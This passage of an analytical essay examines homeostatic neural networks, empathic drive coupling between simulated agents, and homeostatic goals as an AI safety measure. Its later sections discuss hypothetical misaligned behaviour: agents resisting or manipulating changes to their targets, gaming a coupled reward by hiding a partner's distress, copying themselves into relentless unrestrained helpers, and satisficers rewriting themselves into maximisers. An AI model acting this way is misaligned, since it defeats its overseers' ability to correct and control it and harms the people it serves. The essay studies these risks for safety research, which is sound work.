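An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to a classifier. Suppose the network's learning rate is 0.2, and an 8 doubles it while a 3 halves it. The labels have just changed, so the network has a lot to relearn. Suppose each training image removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the learning rate. After 10 images at a rate of 0.2, 0.8¹⁰ of the error is left, or about 11%.

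Now the network sees a 3, mistakes it for an 8 and accepts its effect to learn faster. The rate falls to 0.1 instead of rising to 0.4. After 10 images about 35% of the error is left, compared with less than 1% if the image had been an 8. The network needs about 21 images to get down to 11%, and during that time it is more likely to confuse another 3 with an 8. If it does, the rate falls to 0.05, and getting down to 11% would take about 44 images.

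In this simple model, the learning rate has a viability range from 0 to 2. At 2.5, each correction reverses the direction of the error and makes it 1.5 times as large. Real learners have similar limits. *AutoSGD* (2025) includes a test on a simple mathematical function, where gradient descent was very slow at a rate of 0.5 and unstable at 10.

### What the pseudocode does with a mistake

The prose of *Need is All You Need* implies that an object has its true effect on the network regardless of how the network labels it, as in the example. In the paper's pseudocode, an outline of the program, the program instead looks up the change in learning rate for the label the network chose. It makes this change only if the network then scores better on recent images.

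Under the pseudocode, a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 tries out a doubled learning rate, not a halved one. In the example, the network would benefit from a doubled rate, so the mistake would help. If doubling made things worse, the check on recent images would reject it.

If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a mistake hardly damages the network. Each label the network assigns determines a proposed change to its learning rate, and a wrong label can produce a useful proposal as easily as a right one. The network would have trouble if it gave every image the same label, because it would keep getting the same proposal. Otherwise, its ability to repair a bad learning rate depends little on how well it recognises digits, so most of the circular dependence in Yoshida and Man's definition is missing.

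### Labels that change their meaning

Man and colleagues tested the network under concept shift, where the relationship between data and labels changes over time. For example, if the program swaps the labels 3 and 8, the images stay the same, but every 3 now counts as an 8 and every 8 as a 3. A network that had classified ten equally common digits perfectly would immediately drop to 80% accuracy. It would get every 3 and 8 wrong, which is worse than guessing, so it would have to unlearn the old associations as well as learn new ones.

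The comparison network had a constant learning rate of 0.005. Man and colleagues found that the homeostatic network adapted better to concept shift, and that its advantage was greatest when the labels changed most often. It also did better when the frequency of the changes varied, which they call second-order shift. They plot the accuracies as curves but don't state them in the text, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine.

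They make a more modest claim about vulnerability in general, writing that it does not necessarily impair performance and that self-regulation brings benefits "under certain conditions". *Need is All You Need*, the version for the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is more cautious still. Its abstract describes homeostatic learners as "resilient" to second-order shift, while the other version describes them as having "superior abilities".

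### Why frequent changes favour a variable learning rate

A short calculation reproduces the main pattern without any homeostasis. It uses the same simple model and assumes that every swap returns the error to its full value of 1. Two learners have constant learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4. With a swap every 100 images, their average errors are 0.10 and 0.025, so the faster learner leads by 0.075. With a swap every 10 images, the averages are 0.65 and 0.25, and the lead grows to 0.40. The lead shrinks again if swaps come too quickly for either learner to follow. A network that can raise its learning rate should therefore gain most over one with a low constant rate when labels change often.

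A high rate has a cost that this calculation leaves out. Individual images are a noisy guide to the right weights, and a network that makes large corrections reacts more to the peculiarities of each one. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. For the simplest case they treat, linear regression, their equations lead to a rough formula when the best weights move at a steady speed s and the learning rate η is small:

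average squared distance from the best weights ≈ aη + s²/η²

The term aη comes from noise, and a is larger when the data are noisier. The term s²/η² comes from lagging behind the target. The sum is smallest when η = (2s²/a)^(1/3), so if the target moves eight times as fast, the best learning rate is four times as high. If the target stands still, the best rate shrinks towards zero, which fits the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training.

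Fahrbach and colleagues compared four constant learning rates, from 0.003 to 0.1, for tracking a target that jumped to a new position every 100 steps. The learner with the highest rate moved the most erratically, but it had the smallest total error because it caught up fastest after each jump. They conclude that the best learning rate typically rises when the data are shifting.

Man and colleagues' comparison network had a constant learning rate of 0.005, which might suit slow changes but be far too low for fast ones. If so, the homeostatic network would do better simply because it could raise its rate. A fairer comparison would use the best constant rate for each frequency of change. This objection is weaker for second-order shift, because no constant rate suits both calm and turbulent periods. But that test shows only that the learning rate should vary, not that it should depend on which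 digit the network has just seen.

By the same reasoning, the homeostatic design should do worse when the labels never change. A learning rate that rises and falls with the images then has little advantage over one that a programmer has tuned well, and each unnecessary rise adds noise.

### Ordinary adaptive learning rates

Could an ordinary adaptive learning rate do the same? Engineers had methods for adapting learning rates long before 2022. In *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012) proposed a rule that adjusts learning rates automatically to minimize the expected error at any one time. The rates can rise as well as fall, so they recommend the method for problems that change over time. On a range of tasks, the method matched the best settings they could find by systematic search.

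SAMUEL may be the method most similar to Man and colleagues' pseudocode. *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Local Guarantees* (2022) describes how it chooses among five candidate learning rates, from 0.05 to 1, while the data change without warning. The paper compares SAMUEL with 12 carefully tuned combinations of standard training methods and schedules, using images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Like the pseudocode, SAMUEL tries different rates and favours those that work, but its candidates come from a list instead of from digits.

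Methods other than homeostatic networks also show an advantage that grows with the rate of change. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) reports results for a learning rate computed from the current error and the size of the proposed correction. It did at least as well as a constant rate, and its advantage grew as the data became less stable, even though the computed rate can never increase.

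Man and colleagues did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the size of each weight's corrections, or step size. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows that Adam adjusts step sizes without regard to whether this improves learning overall, and can move them away from better values. On simple problems, an older method called IDBD consistently improved the step sizes because it adjusts them according to their effect on the error. A homeostatic network that checks its learning rate against recent images is more like IDBD than Adam, so even if it beat Adam, the check alone could be the reason.

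Results on a related problem suggest that the learning rate is only part of the difficulty. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) tested networks on CIFAR-10 with the labels shuffled every 2,500 steps. AdamW, a variant of Adam, reached an accuracy of slightly above 40%, while methods that protect useful knowledge from being overwritten kept improving. This makes sense because a network that has learned to recognise wheels and wings can still use those features after the labels "car" and "plane" are swapped, so it should keep the features and change only how they connect to the labels. A single learning rate for the whole network cannot do this, since raising it makes the network overwrite both faster.

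Another approach, described in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (2024), adjusts how much the network forgets by having it learn from the data how far to reset its own weights. One of the paper's tests assigns random labels to MNIST images, so the network has little to carry over from one task to the next. Neither this method nor the protection of useful weights involves anything like a need.

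### What the word "need" adds

These alternatives make it likely that an ordinary adaptive method could match the homeostatic network, though none has been compared with it in the same test. To find out whether need contributes anything, an experimenter could keep the check on recent images but propose random changes in learning rate. If that network did as well, the advantage would come from trying out rates and keeping the good ones. Another test would give objects their true effects, as the prose implies, and compare two networks whose learning rates vary equally. Only one of them could use its recognition of the digits to regulate its rate. If that network did better, the result would support the idea in the title.

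The word describes a real difference in design, at least for the version described in the prose. When an ordinary classifier confuses a 3 with an 8, the training program corrects it, and its ability to learn stays the same. The same mistake can make the homeostatic network slower to learn from the correction. Man and colleagues call this having "skin in the game". It makes the network vulnerable, but it doesn't establish that the network has anything at stake, and neither would better accuracy.

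A network may also regulate itself well but perform its task badly. *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026) reports such a case, using a homeostatic rule that keeps a network near criticality, the border between activity that dies out and activity that spreads through the whole network. Strengthening the rule brought the network closer to that border but progressively lowered its classification accuracy. The paper suggests making the rule take task performance into account. Man and colleagues' pseudocode already does this through its check on recent images, which may be why regulation did not interfere with their network's task.

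Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) cites the paper but does not repeat its experiment. Man and Yoshida have since studied vulnerability in reinforcement learners that must maintain an energy level. In one of their simulations, an agent whose energy falls too low can no longer move to fetch food. This is a much clearer case of vulnerability than the classifier, because the agent's mistakes harm it directly rather than through a check on its recent performance.

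## Agents that share one another's needs

In the simulation where a starving agent can no longer move, it survives only if another agent brings it food. Man and Damasio had suggested "feel empathy" as a rule for their robots. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, explain in *Preventing antisocial robots* why they think AI needs empathy.

Christov-Moore and colleagues criticise work on artificial empathy for concentrating on machines that recognise people's feelings and perform suitable reactions. A machine that can tell when a customer is lonely could use that knowledge to comfort the customer or to sell them something, depending on its goal. The researchers think this kind of empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour. To prevent harmful and irreversible decisions, they want AI that is itself vulnerable and that shares people's feelings as well as recognising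 them.

In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Jonas Kaplan, another co-author of the 2023 paper, argues there that designers cannot write a rule against every bad decision a flexible system might make, because nobody can foresee all its decisions. Threatening the system with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection.

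The comparison between AI and psychopaths has limits. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, accepts that both pursue their goals effectively without guilt or compassion, but notes that psychopaths are conscious and can feel pain, while there is not enough evidence to say the same of AI. Nerantzi also cites a study in which psychopaths tolerated more pain than other people, and this tolerance was associated with indifference to the pain of others. That fits the idea that concern for others depends on one's own vulnerability. But psychopaths have living bodies that can be hurt, so a vulnerable body is evidently not enough to produce this concern, and something must also connect the suffering of others to the agent's own condition.

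### Sharing food

Yoshida and Man tested a simple connection of this kind. They started from a 1997 report by the primatologist Frans de Waal that capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh share food when only one has any. Their simulation has two agents, a possessor with food and a partner without. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until it eats. At every step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner, which can only wait. The run ends when either agent has been low for ten steps in a row.

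The drive is −ln p, the formula for surprise in free-energy theory, but the designers choose p to express how desirable each state is. High energy has p = 0.95 and a drive of 0.05, while low energy has p = 0.05 and a drive of 3.0.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. In the "none" condition, the possessor regulates its own energy and knows nothing of the partner's. In the "cognitive" condition, it also observes the partner's energy. In the "affective" condition, it does not observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counts as its own:

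D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling. In the "full" condition, the possessor has both the observation and the coupling.

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. The coupled drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.55. If the possessor passes food and its own energy stays high, the drive falls to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.08, for a reward of 1.47. An uncoupled possessor's drive would stay at 0.05, so it gains nothing by passing food and risks a drop in its own energy while feeding the partner. Eating is therefore always its better choice.

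When both agents are low, the coupled drive is 4.5. Eating the food reduces it by about 2.9, while passing the food on reduces it by only half as much, so the agent holding the food feeds itself first. It would feed the other agent first if the weight on that agent's drive were above 1.

Yoshida and Man confirmed the analysis by training 20 agents in each condition, with runs of up to 2,000 steps. Without coupling, the possessor rarely passed food, whether or not it could observe the partner's need, and runs stayed short. With coupling, both agents lasted much longer. In the affective condition, the possessor could not tell when the partner was hungry, so it passed food often and the partner got more than it needed. In the full condition, the possessor passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

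The uncoupled possessor let the partner starve, even though this ended the run for both of them, because the drive-reduction reward gave it no reason to keep the run going. When a possessor eats at every step, its internal variable stays high and its drive never changes, so all its rewards are zero and it loses no reward when the run ends. If it had received a reward of 1 for every step it survived, it would have had a reason to feed the partner without any coupling. The finding that only coupled agents help therefore applies to agents with the drive-reduction reward, not to every agent that needs another to stay alive.

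### Fetching food and rescuing a partner

In the next experiment, the agents are in a row of five squares. The food is at the right end, and the partner cannot leave the left end. To help, the possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy now works like a nutrient in Yoshida's simulated animals, with a set point of 0 and limits of −1 and 1. The reward is 100 times the decrease in the squared deviation from the set point. Energy falls by 0.003 per step, and a meal adds 0.1.

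Because drive depends on the squared deviation, the possessor can get more reward by passing the meal to a needier partner than by eating it, even though the partner's drive counts for only half. If the possessor is at −0.3 and the partner at −0.7, eating gives the possessor a reward of 100 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 5, while passing the meal gives it 0.5 × 100 × (0.49 − 0.36) = 6.5. If the possessor were at −0.5 instead, eating would give it 9, so it would do better to eat.

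Possessors again learned to help only when coupled to their partners. Those that could not observe the partner's energy fed the partner at many different energy levels, so the partner's drive varied widely.

In the last of the three environments, both agents can move around a field, collect food and pass it to each other when they are close. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move. Each agent also has a 0.0005 chance at every step of an accident that puts it in this condition, so one of the two is hurt about once in 1,000 steps. Energy falls by 0.001 per step and the run ends at −1, which leaves the other agent about 300 steps to bring food. Coupled agents learned to do this. In one sequence that Yoshida and Man illustrate, an agent collects a food pellet, returns to its immobile partner and feeds it until it can move again.

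Uncoupled agents did not learn to rescue each other, although each was as likely as the other to need rescuing. Their discount factor of 0.99 was too low for them to benefit from reciprocity, since a favour returned 1,000 steps later was worth about 0.00004 of its full value. The result therefore doesn't show that mutual dependence fails to lead to helping.

### Reading need from expressions

In these experiments, the program either gave the possessor the partner's true energy level or used that level to compute the reward. Animals can't observe each other's energy levels directly and have to rely on signs such as facial expressions. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an expression, a list of five numbers that the other agent can see. A small neural network with random, fixed weights computes the expression from the agent's energy level. Both agents have the same network, as two animals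 of one species might have similar faces.

The possessor can observe its own energy level and expression, so it uses them to train a second network, the decoder, to recover the energy level from the expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy level, and adds half of the drive computed from this estimate to its own drive.

The average number of steps for which both agents survived in the row of squares, over 20 runs, was as follows:

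| What the possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Sight of the decoded energy level, no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and sight of the decoded energy level | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never eats survives about 333 steps, so possessors that only observed its need barely helped it. Coupling extended survival about sixfold, to 2,147 ± 558 steps. Adding observation seems to have helped further, with survival of 2,812 ± 368 steps, but the margins of error are wide and the ranges overlap.

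Yoshida and Man did not expect the results in the right-hand column. An untrained decoder produces arbitrary estimates, yet coupled agents that used one kept their partners alive for well over 1,000 steps on average. This did not happen in the food-sharing task, and they suspect the difference is related to energy being continuous.

The estimates may only have to change in the right direction. Suppose a random decoder gives 0.6 for a starving partner and 0.2 for a well-fed one. Both numbers are wrong, but feeding the partner still lowers the estimated drive, from 0.36 to 0.04, so the possessor learns to feed it. If the two values were swapped, the possessor would be punished for feeding it. A mixture of decoders that get the direction right and decoders that get it wrong would explain the large margins of error, around 800 steps. It would not explain the failure in the food-sharing task,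 where some decoders should also have got the direction right. The decoders that get it wrong matter more for safety, because a coupled agent that misreads distress as comfort has an incentive to cause distress.

### Where the concern for others comes from

The researchers added the coupling to the reward; it did not develop out of the agents' own homeostasis. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) call the added term "hypothetical" and conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own regulation.

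With the coupled drive, the reward equals the fall in the possessor's drive plus half the fall in the partner's, which also makes the main result less surprising than it sounds. A programmer could write the second part as a bonus for improving the partner's condition, without considering empathy, and the agent would learn the same behaviour. The experiments do show that an agent can work out from such a reward how to fetch, carry and time its help, and can learn to estimate the partner's need from its own case.

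In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) raises the same worry, that helping is trivial if the reward already contains another agent's welfare. Sanyal rebuilt the experiment with a small hand-written controller that does not learn. It predicts how each course of action will affect its internal state and picks the one with the best score. The partner's death does not end the run, so the controller has no hidden incentive to prevent it.

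In a one-step task, the agent with the food (the possessor) starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. Eating the food leaves the possessor at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19, while passing it leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. The possessor eats when the weight on the partner's distress is below about 0.91 and passes the food when the weight is higher. In a longer task, where the possessor has to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for a rescue when energy fell slowly, but no weight up to 1 was enough when it fell faster. Helping also stopped when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it a wrong value for the partner's energy.

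Sanyal distinguishes this coupling from a bonus because the partner's distress changes the agent's internal state before the agent scores its options. The distinction is slight, because the coupled distress is also one of the four terms in the score. Sanyal concedes that, without coupling, information about the partner cannot affect the score. Observation alone therefore fails to produce helping because of how this controller is built, but it might still lead to helping in a richer system.

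Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), which its author labels "pretty speculative", proposes that agents that learn to predict their own rewards develop empathy without a designer building it in. An agent that has learned to expect low reward when it is hungry might also expect low reward when it sees another agent hungry, because the two situations resemble each other.

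An uncoupled agent's discomfort at its partner's hunger should disappear as the agent keeps learning. *Social drives 1*, a 2025 essay on human social instincts, illustrates this with a hypothetical person whose brain's reward system punishes seeing a spider but not knowing that one is nearby. The person may at first dislike both, but will soon learn that knowing about a spider brings no punishment, and will feel better after closing their eyes. According to the essay, discomfort at a friend's pain lasts in people because the system that produces the reward itself responds to the thought of a friend in pain, and not only to the sight. Yoshida and Man's results are at least consistent with this, since their uncoupled agents observed the partner's need throughout training and did not learn to help.

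In their 2025 paper on embodiment, Christov-Moore and colleagues give another account of how vulnerability could lead an agent to care about others. An agent that can die should seek many ways of staying alive, and other agents can add to its options or take them away, so helping them may benefit it in the long run. They also argue that an agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary around itself, so it may come to treat reliable partners as part of what it has to maintain.

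Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's experiments in support, but those agents extended their concern to a partner only because the programmers changed the drive. Another of their examples has the same weakness. A simulated agent that maximises the variety of its future states and actions gives up some of its own freedom so that a pet can move around more, but someone had to decide that the pet's states count among the agent's own. The argument from reliability is also a problem for eldercare, one of the uses they have in mind, because a person with dementia may be neither reliable nor useful to a robot but is exactly the kind of person it should look after.

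### Coupling as a safety measure

Coupling an agent's drive to its partner's has some advantages over a simple bonus for helping. An agent that receives a point for each meal it delivers could get more reward by keeping its partner hungry. With a coupled drive, pushing the partner from 0 to −0.3 reduces the agent's reward by 4.5. Restoring the partner to 0 later returns the same 4.5, which is worth less because future rewards are discounted. The agent also gains nothing by feeding a partner that has had enough.

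These advantages disappear if the agent can change its estimate of the partner's need without changing the need. Suppose the partner's energy is −0.8. Giving it one meal earns the possessor a reward of 7.5, and the eight meals needed to return it to its set point earn 32 in total. If the possessor could instead cover the partner's face so that the decoder returned 0, it would earn the full 32 at once, and the partner would starve. Like saccharin, the covered face would falsely signal improvement. Yoshida and Man's agents could not do this, because the partner's expression depended only on its energy and they had no action that altered the expression directly. Adding such an action would be a simple way to test whether coupled agents still carry the food.

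People face a similar temptation. *Social drives 1* argues that when a friend's suffering is unpleasant to us, we have a motive to relieve it, but also a motive to look away, to decide that the friend is fine, or to stop seeing the friend as a person. The essay treats it as a puzzle that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all, and its explanations include love, anxiety that holds our attention, and the wish to be admired for compassion. A robot with only a coupled drive would have none of these.

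A programmer could ensure that turning away does not lower the robot's drive, for example by making the robot keep its last estimate of a person's need until it sees them again. But a robot that has not yet discovered someone's distress would still do better not to look, because the discovery would raise its drive.

Changing how people feel can also go wrong when the change is real. According to the essay, sympathy gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, or to interrupt a struggle they find meaningful, and people mostly refrain because they also care about the approval of others. People can also exploit sympathy by acting distressed to direct the behaviour of someone who cares. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, the partner cannot fake its expression, but a person who wanted a robot's attention could fake distress.

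It is also unclear how well this method of reading need would work between different kinds of bodies. The decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. A robot could learn from its own body how its battery level affects its display, but it would not learn from this what a human frown means. Its designers could train it on human faces instead, but then it would not be learning about others from itself, and its vulnerable body would contribute little to its understanding of people.

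Even with a perfect decoder, the designers would have to decide what people need. *Social drives 1* notes that people often wish on others what they would like for themselves. The coupled agent is designed to do the same, since it measures its partner's drive from its own set point. That is harmless when both agents run on the same food, but people differ in how much company, risk or rest they want, and most of what matters to them has no known set point. The designers would also have to choose how much weight the robot gives to each person's needs. At a weight of 0.5, it would put its own need before an equal need in one person. With ten people who each had an equal need, their combined needs would outweigh its own by five to one, and it might drain its battery trying to meet them.

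## Homeostatic goals as a way to stop an AI from going too far

Some AI safety researchers want to use homeostasis to limit what an AI does in the world. The regulated variables need not be part of the agent's body. They may be tasks or human needs, such as the number of paperclips in a bin or a household's supply of water. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), the latter a forum username, argue for this approach in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*.

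Homeostatic goals are meant to prevent an agent from maximising something without limit. The usual example of such an agent is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it always counts one more as an improvement. Organisms rarely behave like this, since both too much and too little food or heat harm them. Pihlakas therefore wants agents to actively avoid excess, which is a stricter requirement than limiting how hard they pursue a goal.

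### Squared distance from a target

The post suggests a simple reward:

reward = −[w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

The drive is a deviation penalty equal to the weighted sum of squared distances, where each weight w is set by how much a goal matters.

Suppose an agent supplies a household that needs 10 units of food and 10 of water. The agent has 20 units of effort, and each unit of food takes 1 while each unit of water takes 2. If its reward is the total units of food and water, it will deliver 20 units of food and no water, because food takes less effort. With the squared formula and equal weights, that delivery scores −(10² + 10²) = −200. Its best option under that formula is 8 units of food and 6 of water, which scores −(2² + 4²) = −20.

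Having a target is enough to stop the agent from delivering surplus food. But if the penalty were the plain distance from each target, the agent would meet the whole need for food first, delivering 10 units of food and 5 of water. Squaring the distance makes it deliver less food to avoid a large shortage of water because, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, a unit is worth more when the shortage is larger.

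Squaring also has side effects. If the designer measures water in tenths of a unit, its squared distance becomes 100 times as large, so the weights have to correct for the choice of units. Squaring also means that one person who lacks 10 units adds 100 to the penalty, while ten people who each lack 1 unit add only 10 in total. That often seems fair, but it lets the agent reduce the penalty for the same total harm by spreading it over more people. Pihlakas warns of a related error, in which the designer misses a large disadvantage to a whole group by measuring it only as many small disadvantages to individuals.

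Pihlakas reports 15 years of successful use of such formulas in workforce planning. This is decent evidence that they balance competing demands, but weaker evidence about safety, because a planning program produces a schedule and cannot act on the world to protect the schedule.

### What follows from the formula, and what doesn't

One of Pihlakas's four claims for this design is that an agent with several such goals can't neglect most of them to push one to an extreme. The household example supports this for goals that are on the list and have sensible weights. But a variable the designer left out has, in effect, a weight of zero, so the agent loses nothing by ruining it. A longer list may help, since it is hard to keep people fed, healthy and in good company while wrecking everything else they care about. Still, the designer would be relying on unchecked connections between listed and unlisted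 variables.

The targets must also be achievable. Suppose a variable is stuck about 100 units from its target, and a unit of effort moves it 1 unit closer before it slips back. Each attempt still earns 199 for the moment, more than the 100 the agent would get for completely correcting a deviation of 10 elsewhere. An agent that looks only at the immediate gain will keep working on the hopeless goal. Pihlakas calls such a goal a "negative utility monster" and says the agent must sometimes abandon one, but the formula includes no rule for doing so.

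The next claim is that the agent rests when its work is done. Once every variable is at its target, no action can raise the current reward, but acting doesn't lower it either if those variables stay where they are. To make the agent prefer rest, the designer has to add a penalty for effort or for disturbing the surroundings, and Pihlakas suggests including "low impact" among the goals. Many human needs also return. Someone who has had enough novelty today will want more tomorrow, so an agent that looks after such needs will never finish, although it may have only a limited amount to do each day.

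Pihlakas also argues that targets lower the stakes of each goal. This is true of gains. Under a squared penalty, an agent with a food shortage of 3 can gain at most 9 by correcting it, so there is no enormous reward that could justify a drastic act. Losses have no such limit, and a shortage of 1,000 brings a penalty of a million. Anyone who can push a variable far from its target, or credibly threaten to, can therefore make the agent drop everything else. A designer could cap the penalty, but an agent already past the cap would have no reason to stop the variable from moving further from its target.

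The last claim is that the agent will be easier to correct. Pihlakas expects it to accept new targets because its designers would build it to assume that targets change, which gives it little reason to plan far ahead. But the formula doesn't specify which targets the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose its target is 100 paperclips, it has made all 100, and its operators are about to lower the target to 50. If it judges the future by its present target, it would receive a penalty of 2,500 at every step for having only 50 paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

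If the agent judges each future state by whatever target applies at that time, it has no reason to resist a change of target, but it does have a reason to influence its operators. With 40 paperclips and a target of 100, it could avoid a penalty of 3,600 by persuading them to lower the target to 40. Pihlakas wants an agent that neither resists changes nor induces them, and lists this as an unsolved problem. The post also proposes goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators. These might well make the agent easier to correct, but a designer could also give them to a maximiser.

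### An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips

In Pihlakas's example of resting, an AI tasked with making 100 paperclips makes about that many and then stops. The example is less reassuring if the agent considers what might happen to the paperclips afterwards.

Suppose the agent's only goal is to have 100 paperclips in the bin, with a weight of 1. When the bin holds 100, the reward is 0. If there is a 1% chance that someone will empty the bin, the expected reward is −0.01 × 100² = −100, the same as if the agent were certain to end up 10 paperclips short. A lock that cuts the risk to 0.1% raises the expected reward by 90. A guarded vault that cuts it to 0.01% adds another 9. Each further precaution adds a smaller amount, so an agent whose reward doesn't penalize effort always does better by adding one more.

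Squaring the distance from the target makes this worse. If the penalty were the plain distance, the agent's penalty from the original risk would be only 1. Squaring makes the agent balance food against water, but it also makes the agent willing to take extreme measures to avoid a rare, large loss.

The designer can limit these precautions by penalizing effort. With a penalty of 20 for each precaution, the agent buys the lock but not the vault. Other goals can also limit precautions that interfere with them, such as those that use money the household needs for food. Both limits depend on how much the agent loses by taking a precaution, which is a separate decision from the target of 100.

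Pihlakas points out that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually intends to take them away, so the bin need not stay full. This is a good reason to define the task as, for example, handing over 100 paperclips by Friday, after which the agent has no paperclips left to protect. If the designer instead made the target the number of paperclips in the bin, the agent would count it as a loss when the customer collected them. Even with the handover target, the agent could still gain a little by making the handover more certain to succeed.

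In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a user called faul sname argued that homeostatic agents are easier to work with because people can predict when they will turn against a partner, such as when the partner stands between a thirsty agent and its water. By contrast, a paperclip maximiser might cooperate for decades and then attack because it calculated that doing so would yield 0.01% more paperclips.

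A critic asked whether the homeostatic agent would try to reduce the chance of losing its balance. If so, the critic said, it was a maximiser under a "paper-thin disguise", and if not, it was unlikely to be very capable. In reply, faul sname said the agent could be designed to act only when a predicted risk exceeded an acceptable level, rather than to minimise the risk. If the paperclip agent accepted a risk of 0.1%, it would stop after fitting the lock. This solves the problem in the example, but it replaces Pihlakas's formula, in which every reduction in risk counts, with a threshold.

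### Satisficing

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, which it meets if it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argues that if such an agent can rewrite its own program, the easiest way to reach the threshold may be to turn itself into a maximiser.

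A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who needs to expect 9 paperclips, is about to toss a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she turned herself into a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10 after a win, so her expectation would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

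Pihlakas's agent doesn't have this motive for rewriting itself, because it already maximises its reward. It also handles some gambles better. Armstrong's satisficer would be satisfied with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. The squared formula penalises both the near-certain shortage and the huge surplus. But Pihlakas's agent is a maximiser with a limit on its utility, and Armstrong notes that such an agent might "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has.

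### A mild agent with a relentless helper

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a similar worry in a comment on Pihlakas's post. He imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, meaning that it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Its laziness would keep it from building a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, but it could rent a server, copy its own program and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond. Byrnes compares this to a person in debt who takes a stimulant to concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job.

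The figures from the paperclip example show why the agent might make a copy of itself. After fitting the lock, it still expects to lose 10 from theft, but it doesn't add the vault because it would lose 20 by taking another precaution. If the original loses only 1 by making the copy, and nothing from the copy's efforts, it gains almost 9 overall. Giving it more goals doesn't remove this incentive, because it can attend to those itself while the copy works on the bin.

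Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but argues that the agent would be accountable for whatever its helper did, and that legally nobody should release helpers that run out of control. Pihlakas also says that a properly built helper would take the original agent's other goals into account and stop building walls once its effort was more useful elsewhere, and that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but was never meant to be sufficient.

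The point about other goals is a good answer to the worry that the agent would build a helper that cares only about paperclips. If the original agent wants the household to have water, it has a reason not to build a machine that would use all the water to make concrete. The point works less well for a helper that shares all of the original agent's goals but isn't lazy. Such a helper would keep reducing the risks to every goal at once, and the original agent would have no reason to stop it. Legal liability deters the agent only if it expects people to find out and the penalty affects something it regulates.

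One way to close the gap is to penalise the agent for its helper's effort as if the agent had made that effort itself. The designer would then have to define which later events count as the agent's doing, including the work of a helper's helper or of a person the agent had hired. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post called it "very tricky" to write a rule against releasing or becoming a maximiser. Pihlakas's argument that homeostatic goals are necessary still holds, but Pihlakas concedes that they can't by themselves stop an AI from going too far.

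Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, also describes a lazy mind that builds a hard-working servant. They expect that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a "surface patch", which would fail as the AI became more capable. Their main reason is that planning that pushes the world in some direction seems simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little, avoids pushing too much and never builds anything that pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from past research and don't cite an experiment. Pihlakas's formula is about as simple as a linear sum, which counts somewhat against their argument, but it doesn't address whether the AI builds helpers that push harder.

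The objection also depends on what the agent can do. One reader of Pihlakas's post liked the design for AI that has roughly human intelligence and speed and cannot make many copies of itself. Such an agent would find it much harder to obtain a relentless helper, though it might still hire one.

### Quantilizing and aiming for an average

Quantilizing restrains an agent by making its choices partly random. The designer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and the agent picks at random from the 1% it rates highest. This limits how much it can favour a strange plan that only looks good. If one in a million ordinary actions is catastrophic, the quantilizer will choose one at most once in 10,000 decisions on average.

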